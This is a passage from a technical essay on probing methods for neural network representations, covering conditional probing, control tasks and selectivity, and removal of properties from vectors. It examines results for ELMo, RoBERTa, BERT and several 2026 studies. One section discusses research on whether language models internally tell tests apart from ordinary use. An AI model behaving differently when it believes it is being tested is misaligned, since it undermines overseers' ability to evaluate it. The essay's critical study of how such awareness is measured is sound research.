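The baselined result is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, which suggests that the representation is much worse than the embedding. The conditional result is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits, because the representation resolves all the ambiguity that the embedding leaves. The baselined result is negative because the representation doesn't repeat what the embedding already provides.

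Subtracting the baselined result from the conditional one gives *H*_V(*T*|*R*) − *H*_V(*T*|*B*,*R*), or 0.9 bits in the example. This is the usable information that the representation lacks and the embedding would add.

Conditional probing can also avoid the dispute about memorisation. Both probes can learn a table of words and tags from the embedding, so subtracting one score from the other removes the table's contribution, even if both probes memorise well. This works only to the extent that the embedding lets a probe identify words. If the representation makes words easier to identify, the difference between the scores still includes some of the benefit of memorising.

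### What ELMo and RoBERTa add to their embeddings

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on OntoNotes, a corpus of annotated English, and on sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared ELMo's two contextual layers with its context-independent word vectors. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
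|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On coarse tags, the conditional result is higher than the baselined one by 0.02 bits for layer 1 and 0.04 bits for layer 2. Layer 2 therefore lacks more of the information in the embedding, as expected if deeper layers retain less about word identity.

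The trend is clearer in RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT that has 12 layers above its embedding. The next table gives the remaining uncertainty, in bits, for a linear probe that receives only a layer and for one that also receives the embedding.

| Layer | Coarse tags, alone | Coarse tags, with embedding | Dependency labels, alone | Dependency labels, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.336 | 0.335 | 1.468 | 1.466 |
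| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.827 | 0.763 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 |

A probe trained on the layer alone does best at layer 4, and by layer 12 its uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag has risen by 0.044 bits. When the probe also receives the embedding, the rise is only 0.007 bits. About five sixths of the apparent decline therefore comes from information that the embedding can supply. The part-of-speech information that RoBERTa adds beyond the embedding stays almost fully usable up to the last layer.

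For dependency labels, most of the decline remains after adding the embedding. Between layers 4 and 12, uncertainty rises by 0.119 bits without the embedding and by 0.089 bits with it. For named entities and sentiment, adding the embedding hardly changes the trend. That makes sense if the embedding matters most for properties that the word largely determines. A linear probe on the embedding alone predicts the correct coarse tag for 91% of words but the correct dependency label for only 67%.

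Small differences in these results mean little. At layer 0, the probe "with embedding" received the same vector twice, so the gaps of 0.001 and 0.002 bits can only be noise. For sentiment, adding the embedding worsened a layer 4 probe by 0.004 bits, although in theory extra input cannot hurt.

### How far this settles the layer question

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer owed its small lead in tagging accuracy to word identity. Conditional probing mostly supports this explanation. It reduces the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on coarse tags, and to 0.01 on fine tags, which are closer to the tags Hewitt and Liang used. The published figures have only two decimals and no error ranges, so the 0.01 lead may not be real.

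The first layer is ahead on all five properties with both methods, so the results don't support choosing the second layer for its higher selectivity. For parts of speech, the best reading is that the two layers add nearly the same amount of usable information to the embedding.

This answer holds for linear probes. With an unlimited family of probes, every layer would have the same conditional result. Even MLP probes might bring the layers' results closer together, for example if the second layer still contains word identity in a form that linear probes can't extract.

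The probe family also determines what counts as "beyond the word". If the first layer combines the two embedding coordinates that mark nouns into one, conditional probing with linear probes counts the new coordinate as the layer's contribution, although it doesn't depend on context. Some of the 0.2 bits that ELMo and RoBERTa add may come from such changes to how word information is encoded. A baseline with a separate coordinate for each word type would remove more of this contribution, because a linear probe could then learn the usual tag of every word in the training text.

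A positive conditional result does not show that training produced the information. The researcher has to repeat the measurement on a random encoder to find out what the network learned.

### Other baselines

Sun and Kazakov (2026) included this check in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*. They ran the language model Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that calls external tools, such as a customer database. The output of one call, such as a customer number, may become part of a later call. A linear probe received the model's vectors for two calls and predicted whether the later call used output from the earlier one.

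The order of the agent's tool calls already gives a strong hint about their dependencies, so the baseline used five numbers describing the calls' positions. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a true dependency above a false one. Adding the vectors raised it from 0.792 to 0.869, an improvement of 0.077. When Sun and Kazakov added the tools' names to the baseline, its score rose to 0.823 and the improvement from the vectors fell to 0.041. About half of the original improvement could therefore come from knowing which tools the agent had called.

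With vectors from an untrained copy of the model, the score fell 0.053 below the positional baseline. The best probe in the family would have ignored these vectors and matched the baseline, but this probe had 10,240 extra inputs and only 1,129 pairs of calls to learn from, so it probably overfitted. Sun and Kazakov attribute the whole difference of 0.131 between the trained and untrained models to training. But part of that difference arose because the untrained vectors made the probe worse, so the trained model's improvement of 0.077 over the baseline is the safer figure.

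In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a network that receives the moves of a game of Othello. A move can flip discs already on the board to the other colour. Garg's baseline recorded who had placed each disc but left out the flips. When a linear probe had to label each square as black, white or empty, adding the network's vectors to this baseline lowered its accuracy by 0.001. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from one player's point of view, the vectors raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99.

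A non-linear probe for black and white closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so the near-zero result does not mean that the network ignores flips when it represents colours. The network probably stores whether a disc belongs to the player to move, and separately stores whose turn it is. To get the colour, a probe has to combine the two in the same way as the two coordinates that marked nouns, which a linear probe cannot do.

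Garg also shows that a conditional result can fall even when the representation is no worse. In this experiment, small Transformers estimated an effect from the results of several studies. The probe predicted the total weight the studies deserve, with each study's reported sampling error as the baseline. The measure was *R*², the share of the target's variance that a probe explains, which for a suitable family is V-information on a different scale. When Garg switched to data with relatively more sampling error, the conditional result fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the most a linear probe could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation supplied about 95% of the available improvement both times.

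The same problem arises when comparing languages. If few words in a language are ambiguous, the embedding leaves little uncertainty, so even an excellent representation can add only a little. Dividing the conditional result by the uncertainty the embedding leaves would make the comparison fairer. For coarse tags in English, RoBERTa's embedding leaves 0.335 bits, and the last layer removes 0.219 of them, or about 65%.

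## Which control suits labels that do not depend on the word?

Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a random label because the obvious shortcut in part-of-speech tagging is to memorize a tag for each word. Many current probes predict properties that aren't tied to a single word, such as whether a prompt contains a false claim or whether a model's reasoning will lead to the right answer. Such a probe often reads the vector at the last token of the prompt, which may be the same token every time, such as a question mark. A control task with one label per word type would then give every prompt the same label. Any probe would score 100% on it, so selectivity could never be above zero.

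### Match the control to the shortcut

A shortcut is a feature of the input that lets a probe predict the labels without using the property under study. It helps on test data only if the probe can read it from the vectors and the same values appeared in training. A good control has the same shortcut as the real task and removes everything else that could help the probe predict the labels.

Suppose a probe predicts whether exam questions from 40 school subjects are hard. If physics questions are mostly hard and geography questions mostly easy, the probe could do well by recognising the subject. The control should therefore give each subject one random label and keep the same vectors, probe design and split between training and test questions. If all 40 subjects occur in both the training and test sets, a probe that recognises them perfectly can score 100% on the control. If some occur only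 in the test set, the highest possible score falls, as it does for unseen word types.

### Why a random label for each example fails

Some researchers instead draw a new label for every example, or shuffle the labels among the examples, as in *Knowing Before Answering*. Every probe should then score at chance on new examples, because its answer depends on the example's vector and on the training data, and the random label is independent of both. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

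P(correct) = Σ P(the probe answers *k*) × P(the label is *k*), summed over all labels *k*.

If there are *K* equally common labels, the second factor is always 1/*K*, and so is the sum, whatever the probe answers. On average,

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − 1/*K*.

The control subtracts the same number from the accuracy of a linear probe as from that of an MLP with a million parameters, so apart from noise, it ranks them as accuracy alone would. If one label is more common than the others, a probe can do better by always choosing it, but a larger capacity to memorise still does not help.

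Labels of this kind do measure memorisation if the researcher scores the probe on its own training examples, as *Pareto Probing* did. They can also reveal leakage between training and test data. Suppose a dataset contains several paraphrases of each question and the researcher splits them at random, so that most test questions have a near copy in the training data. If all paraphrases of a question share one random label, the probe can recognise the question and recall its label. With two equally common labels, a control accuracy of 65% would suggest that the probe recalled the labels of about 30% of the test examples and guessed the rest, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. If each paraphrase had its own random label, control accuracy would stay near 50% despite the leak.

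Random labels also reveal the bias from choosing a layer by its test score. If a researcher probes every layer and reports only the best test score, that score will usually be above chance even with random labels, because it is the highest of many chance results.

### Random answers to questions about images

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used one random label per question to check probes of a model that answers questions about images. They trained five versions of the model. Each processes the image, then generates a series of vectors meant to help it reason about the image before it answers. Linear probes predicted the correct answer, A to D, for the 191 questions of V\*Bench, a test of visual search. One probe read the vector from which the model produces its answer, and another read an intermediate vector that the model feeds back into itself.

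For the control, the researchers assigned each question a fixed random label, one of four equally likely letters. They trained the probe on four fifths of the questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had tested every question. No question was in both the training and test data in the same round, so the expected control accuracy is 25% for any probe.

Zhang and colleagues report selectivity above 25 points at the answer vector for all five versions, and below 10 points at the fed-back vector. They conclude that the probe's capacity alone does not explain the result at the answer vector. This is correct, but a control with random answers adds nothing to the argument. The conclusion already follows from how they divided the data, because a probe cannot recall the answer to a question it has never seen.

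The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent. The last column is for another probe, whose input was the average of the vectors for the question's tokens.

| Model version | Answer vector | Fed-back vector | Question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 32.5 | 54.4 |
| Noise added to the inputs in training | 66.0 | 41.9 | 57.5 |
| Training target for the vectors dropped midway | 64.9 | 33.0 | 62.2 |
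| Vectors in two stages | 50.2 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| Vectors in three stages | 48.7 | 34.6 | 43.9 |

The reported bounds are hard to reconcile with these accuracies. For the version trained with noise, the fed-back vector gives 41.9% accuracy, 17 points above the expected control accuracy. The vector's selectivity could be below 10 only if the control scored more than 31.9%. With 191 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so random labels would rarely produce such a score.

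The control also doesn't account for how common each real answer is. A is correct for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A scores 37.2%. Four of the five probes on the fed-back vector scored lower than that, but they appear 7.5 to 10.6 points better than guessing if the baseline is 25%. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing control labels in proportion to the real ones. Using 37.2% as the baseline strengthens the claim that a linear probe can recover little about the answer from the fed-back vectors. But the probe had 2,048 inputs and only about 150 training questions, so it could easily have missed information that was there.

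The last column shows another limit of random answers. In the version whose training target was dropped midway, a probe on the question tokens scored 62.2%, only 2.7 points below a probe on the answer vector, so most of what the latter found may have been readable from the question tokens. Those tokens' vectors may contain information from the image, so this baseline doesn't isolate the wording of the question either.

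### Positions in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed the vectors at each token of such chains on 25 reasoning tasks. To label a vector, they inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They called the vector "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. On average, 17% of the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering.

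A linear probe then had to predict this label from the vector alone. The researchers split the data into five parts by question, so the probe never saw a test question's chain in training. But vectors from early positions in a chain recover more often than those from later positions, so a probe could estimate a vector's position and predict the usual success rate there.

Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this shortcut. In the first, all vectors at the same position in the chain share one random label, for example "recovering" at position 57 and "failed" at position 58. In the second, they keep the real labels but shuffle them among the vectors at each position. If 20% of the vectors at position 57 were labeled "recovering" before the shuffle, 20% still are, but those labels now belong to random questions.

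The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the 25 tasks. An AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a recovering vector above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. One of the selectivities is off by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Labels | Llama: score | Llama: selectivity | Qwen: score | Qwen: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | – | 0.796 | – |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
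| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

A probe that could read the exact position would score close to 1 on the first control. The linear probes scored only about 0.6, presumably because neighbouring positions have similar vectors but unrelated labels. The real success rates probably change more gradually along the chain, so a probe could predict them from a rough estimate of the position. The position shortcut is therefore harder to use in the first control than in the real task.

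Shuffling labels within positions solves this problem because it preserves the real success rates. Llama's real probes averaged 0.836 and its control probes 0.552, which suggests that position explains little of the real score on average. Position matters much more on some tasks, such as multistep arithmetic, where Llama's real probe scored 0.879 and the control about 0.70. On causal judgement, Qwen's real probe scored 0.524, and its selectivity was positive (0.042) partly because the control fell below 0.5. The finding that all 50 probes had positive selectivity against this control is therefore a little weaker than it sounds.

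The shuffled control controls only for position. Shuffling also removes differences between questions in the labels, so a probe that recognises easy questions, whose vectors may be recovering at most positions, would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones. Its selectivity would be high even if it could not tell good steps from bad ones within a chain. To check for this, the researcher could compare the probe's scores only between vectors from the same question. The token may be another shortcut, if vectors at digits or equals signs are recovering more often than others. Shuffling the labels among vectors that share both a token and a rough position would test for this.

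Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. A control that assigns a random label to each position is useless here, because the labels in one task are unrelated to those in another, and a probe can't apply what it learned on one to the next. The shuffled control still works, since the real success rates may follow similar patterns in different tasks. The shuffled control scored 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

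### Splits that leave no types to memorise

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity was negative for dependency length and depth, where the training and test data shared word types. Five other tasks involve predicting statistics of the text, such as how common a token is or how likely it is after the one or two tokens before it. For these tasks, the researchers put 80% of the types in the training data and the other 20% in the test data, so that no type occurred in both. A type here is a single token, a pair of tokens or a sequence of three, and the control gives each type a random value.

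The score for these tasks is *R*², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average value. The control probes had learned from noise and did worse than such a probe on new types, so their *R*² was negative throughout. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so it was higher than the real probe's own score and in some cases above 1, the highest possible *R*².

With accuracy, a control like this subtracts a constant. With *R*², it can mislead, because a more flexible probe may fit the noise more closely, make larger errors on new types and therefore appear more selective. Hewitt and Liang's measure was meant to make such a probe appear less selective. When the training and test types are disjoint, *R*² on the real task is easier to interpret by itself.

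A disjoint split can also leave shortcuts in the parts of a type. The researchers kept only those test pairs whose two tokens had both occurred in the training data. The logarithm of a token's probability after another token is a sum of two terms:

log *p*(token | previous token) = log *p*(token) + PMI(token; previous token).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the previous token changes the probability. The first term depends only on the token itself, so a probe that has learned how common each token is can partly predict the value for a new pair. In the best layer of the language model Pythia-1B, *R*² was 0.824 for the whole sum and 0.625 for PMI alone. For sequences of three tokens, where the corresponding PMI measures the effect of the earliest token, the values were 0.764 and 0.179. Most of the score for longer sequences therefore probably comes from their shorter parts.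 A researcher could control for this by giving each token a random value and using it for every pair that ends in that token.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* relies on disjoint types instead of a control task. It probes single tokens, whole words and full prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The training and test sets share no tokens for the single-token probes and no words for the others. The earlier objection that a probe could memorise pieces of words therefore applies only to the word and prompt probes.

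The choice of what to keep disjoint matters most for prompts. Each word appears in several prompt wordings, so if the researchers had divided the prompts at random, a probe could have learned the count for "apple" from one wording and recalled it for another. Dividing by word prevents this, but a probe could still beat guessing by reading the word's length, since words with three p's are probably longer on average than words with one. Assigning a random count to each word length would measure how easily the probe can do this. Choosing words of the same lengths for every count would be better still, because it removes the shortcut.

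### Patterns in how the examples were chosen

People who collect and label examples can accidentally introduce annotation artefacts, which are patterns that predict the labels. In edge probing tests, a classifier predicts grammatical and semantic labels for words or phrases from their vectors. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports several biases in common datasets for these tests, including ones that rewarded memorisation. Once Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the biases, trained language models did clearly better than random encoders, even with ordinary probes.

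Random labels detect such artefacts poorly because they break the labels' link to both the artefact and the property being probed. The researcher also needs a baseline that keeps the real labels but can use only the suspected artefact.

The concept-learning study uses both a control task and a baseline for subject–verb agreement. Its probe reads the start of a sentence, up to the word before the verb, and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In every sentence, one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets". The control task assigns random labels according to the last token before the verb. As a baseline, the researchers also recorded the most common real label for each last token.

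This table predicted 84.7% of the verbs correctly, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the plural. It was probably this accurate because of how the sentences were selected. If "cabinets" comes just before the verb and differs in number from the subject, the verb must be singular. A probe could learn this rule without identifying the subject. The real probe reached about 93%, so it made less than half as many errors as the table. Comparing the probe with the table is more informative than comparing it with the majority label, which would credit the probe with accuracy that can be achieved from the last token alone.

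### One wording among many

In some methods, the researcher's choice of prompt can influence the result more than the model does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines research on whether language models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. The usual method averages a model's vectors separately over prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtracts one average from the other. Researchers then score how well the resulting direction separates other test-like prompts from ordinary ones.

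No probe is trained on the labels here, so there is no classifier whose capacity needs a control. But the researcher still has to decide how to word the prompts. Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then paired each of the first with each of the second to make 36 pairs of prompts with identical task text.

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending only on the pair of wordings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within this range. A correlation across four models is usually weak evidence, but Noël found that the trend for a given pair was largely the same on separate halves of the test items.

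The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built from the same wordings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different wordings, the average was 0.375. Stable differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël estimated that a comparison between models using one pair of wordings had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

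A probe could also separate the test-like items from the ordinary ones by their form, because the test-like items were artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real requests from users. Noël reports that a direction built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises a test.

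These findings do not transfer directly to trained probes. Noël studied differences between averages, mostly in small models, and chose the 36 pairs deliberately instead of sampling them from published research. But a trained probe has a similar weakness if every prompt in its data has the same wording. Neither new examples with that wording nor random labels can show whether the probe would work with other wordings. To find out, the researcher has to train the probe on some wordings and test it on others.

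### A worked choice of control

Suppose a researcher wants to test if a model's vectors encode whether a document in the prompt contains the answer to a question. The dataset has 500 documents with four questions each, two answerable and two not. Each question appears in three prompt wordings, which makes 6,000 prompts. A linear probe reads the vector at the last token, and the researcher splits the prompts by document so that no document appears in both the training and the test data.

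Memorising the documents would help a probe little, because each has as many answerable as unanswerable questions and none is in both the training and test sets. The questions' opening words are more of a concern, because in this dataset "When did" questions are usually answerable and "Why did" questions usually are not. The researcher therefore runs several tests, first with all three wordings in both sets and then with one wording kept for testing. The accuracies below are in per cent.

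| Labels | Same wordings | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 90 | 81 |
| One random label per document | 50 | 50 |
| One random label per opening phrase | 84 | 76 |
| Real labels shuffled among questions with the same opening | 67 | 66 |

The score of 50% with one label per document does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because the test documents are new. The score is still worth checking, since 70% would suggest that some test documents had near copies in the training set.

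With one random label per opening phrase, the probe scores 84%, so it can easily recognise the openings. Subtracting this from the real score of 90% gives a selectivity of only 6 points, which makes the real result look weak. But the opening phrase completely determines the label in this control, whereas in the real data a table of each opening's most common label would be right only about 68% of the time. Shuffled labels are the better control here because they preserve how well the opening predicts the label. The real score is 23 points higher than the shuffled one with the same wordings and 15 points higher with a new wording. The 15-point difference is the one to report if the claim is meant to hold for prompts in general.

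The researcher could also remove the shortcut from the data by preparing two versions of the document for each question, one with the sentence that contains the answer and one with that sentence replaced by another of the same length. Each question would then be answerable in one version and unanswerable in the other, so its opening words could not predict the label. Both versions should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the probe is not tested on a close copy of a training document. The substituted sentence might fit the text badly, and a probe could learn to detect the break, so the researcher should also replace a sentence unrelated to the answer in the answerable version.

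## Does a selective probe show that the model uses the property?

A selective probe can read a property that the model never uses. The probe's score depends only on the vectors of one layer, while the model's output also depends on what the later layers do with those vectors. Suppose a layer stores in one coordinate whether a noun is singular or plural, and all later weights on that coordinate are zero. A linear probe could read the noun's number perfectly but do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. But changing the coordinate would not change the model's output.

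A control on the labels cannot show whether the model uses the property, because it changes what the probe learns without changing the model. If two networks are identical up to the probed layer and differ only above it, every probe has the same accuracy and selectivity on both, even if only one network uses the property. Gain, description length and V-information have the same limitation, because they are also calculated from the vectors and the labels. To find out whether a network uses the property, a researcher has to vary whether the network's task requires it, or change the vectors and observe the output.

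### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose an answer. They built similar datasets in which all subjects, or all objects, were singular.

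For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs from the full collection, where the property varied. One kind of network added up word vectors, and the others used LSTMs. An MLP probe with 200 hidden units then predicted the property from the frozen sentence vectors. The probe's training and test sentences shared no target words, so type memorisation cannot explain its accuracy. The table gives that accuracy in per cent, first for networks trained on varied data and then for those trained on constant data; guessing would score 50%.

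| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average of its vectors | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum of each coordinate | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last vector | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The two scores never differ by more than 2.6 points. The experiment did not test whether the networks trained on varied data used tense, so they may have. But a researcher could not have told from the probe's score which networks had a reason to use tense.

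Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on raw text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the averaging LSTM. A network's representations can therefore retain a property from its initial word vectors even if its task doesn't require it.

The constant datasets probably still contained some present-tense verbs, because the automatic rule for finding tense agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels on 89% of sentences. Tracking tense would have helped the network only if these verbs were related to the correct answers.

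### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT still predicted words. They used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that this classifier can no longer use them. If *W* is the classifier's matrix, every projected vector *h*′ satisfies *Wh*′ = 0.
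3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until it is at most one point more accurate than always guessing the commonest label.

Each round removes directions from the vectors, and removing enough directions damages any representation. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. The table compares the results as percentages. With intact vectors, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

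| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

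A probe found the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Across the six properties, there was almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

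Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels among the properties that matter for predicting words, but the evidence is weak. They removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing as many random directions hurt prediction nearly as much.

Accuracy was 94% in these tests because the word BERT had to predict was in its input. In training, BERT mostly predicts hidden words, and on those its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about phrase ends then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal, which by the researchers' rule is no evidence that BERT uses them.

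The procedure can also remove information that is only correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra vector and retrained the step that predicts words. With coarse tags, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing tag was enough to explain the damage. The score exceeds the original 94% because retraining with the extra label improves intact vectors too. With dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably destroyed other information as well.

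They call this check selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, which they consider unsuitable here. Control labels would be a poor comparison because each word type gets a random label, and removing that label from the vectors would remove information about the word itself, which BERT needs to predict the word.

### Steering without decoding

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares what one can read from a language model's vectors with what one can make the model do. The preprint covers 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the model's vectors over prompts with worked examples and over prompts without them. The difference between the averages is called a function vector. Adding it to the model's vectors on a new prompt can make the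 model perform the task without examples.

Nadaf decoded answers with the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, converting a vector into scores over the vocabulary, and applies it to earlier layers. Steering counted as successful if the model answered correctly more than 10% of the time, and decoding if the correct token was among the ten most probable more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of model and task, both succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only decoding in three, and neither in one. With the best prompt wording, steering made Llama 3.1 8B name the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens never recovered it in more than 5.6% of cases.

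This gap is less surprising given that the lens was applied to vectors from unsteered runs. Without steering or examples, the same model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there was often no answer to find. A steered answer also counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens had to produce the answer's first token immediately.

Nadaf then trained MLP probes on every other layer, with a control that gave each input a random answer from the task's list. Because no test input appeared in the training data, this control measured only how often a probe could succeed by guessing common answers. Nadaf required at least 5 points of selectivity, and by this standard the probes could decode the answer in five of the ten combinations where the lens had failed. The clearest case was first letters in a version of Gemma 2 9B, where the probe scored 91%,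 the control 35% and the lens 8%.

Three of the other five combinations involved naming an object's colour. The correct colour was among the probe's top ten answers at least 82% of the time, but the control scored higher. Nadaf concludes that none of the decoders tried could recover the colour. But the task has only about eight colours, so a probe that always listed all of them would be right every time, and the result does not show whether the vectors contain the colour.

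The paper reports 1,272 probes in total, including controls, but its breakdown by model lists 1,272 for each condition, which would make 2,544.

Nadaf also reports a "memorization fraction" of 0.72. Of the 591 probes that had the correct answer among their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples, 426 (72%) did so for fewer than 10% of the test examples. The fraction therefore describes only probes that had fitted their training data, and it does not use the control scores. The paper does not specify whether the 591 include control probes. If they do, many of the failures were inevitable, because nothing in a new input predicts its randomly assigned answer.

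Nadaf writes that control tasks were designed to detect exactly this, but the failures are ordinary overfitting, not type memorisation.

The failures also don't show that the model lacked the information. In Mistral 7B, the lens always ranked the correct past tense in its top ten, while the best MLP probe never did. The probe probably failed because nearly every verb has its own past tense, so the test answers never appeared as training labels and the probe learned to assign them low probability.

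The comparison also doesn't show whether the models use the information that the probes decode. Steering shows that adding something to the vectors can change the output, but testing whether a model depends on a property it already represents requires removing or altering that property.

### Deleting one direction

A common way to do this is to delete the direction that a linear probe uses. If *ŵ* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

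*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*.

Researchers try to delete the property from the model's vectors, then run the rest of the model. They take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and a negligible drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in the vectors.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks, including Transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer design that, like an LSTM, updates a memory as it reads. The tasks included parity (outputting after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), counting open brackets, and tracking a series of reorderings of three objects. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors. Probe accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion for bracket depth in a Transformer,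 and 98.7% before and 98.8% after for parity in Mamba.

Jiang gives the example of a vector that stores the answer *y* twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate and the researcher deletes it, which leaves (0, *y*). If the later layers also read the first coordinate, the deletion ruins the output, even though the vector still contains the answer. If they read the second, the deletion doesn't change the output, even though they depend completely on the answer.

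These probes had passed a control with shuffled labels. Jiang exchanged whole sequences of labels between inputs, so each position kept its usual mix of labels but the labels no longer matched the input. With ten such shuffles, control probes scored about 50% on parity and 24% on bracket depth, as expected from knowing the position alone. The real probes reached almost 100% on both. The control rules out position as the explanation, but it does not measure the effect of a deletion.

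Jiang next applied iterative nullspace projection, as Elazar and colleagues had, and removed up to 100 of the 128 directions. The table gives averages over four networks of each kind. A loss of 100% means the network's accuracy fell to chance.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (%) | Loss, probe's directions (%) | Loss, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Transformer | 96 | 65.6 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
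| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Brackets, Transformer | 100 | 31.4 | 93.2 | 58.6 |

According to Jiang, deleting one direction caused a loss of at most 4.9% on parity and the reordering task, so the larger removal reverses the conclusion that the networks did not need the property. But an appendix lists single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, which are hard to reconcile with that maximum. The contrast between the two methods may be smaller than Jiang claims.

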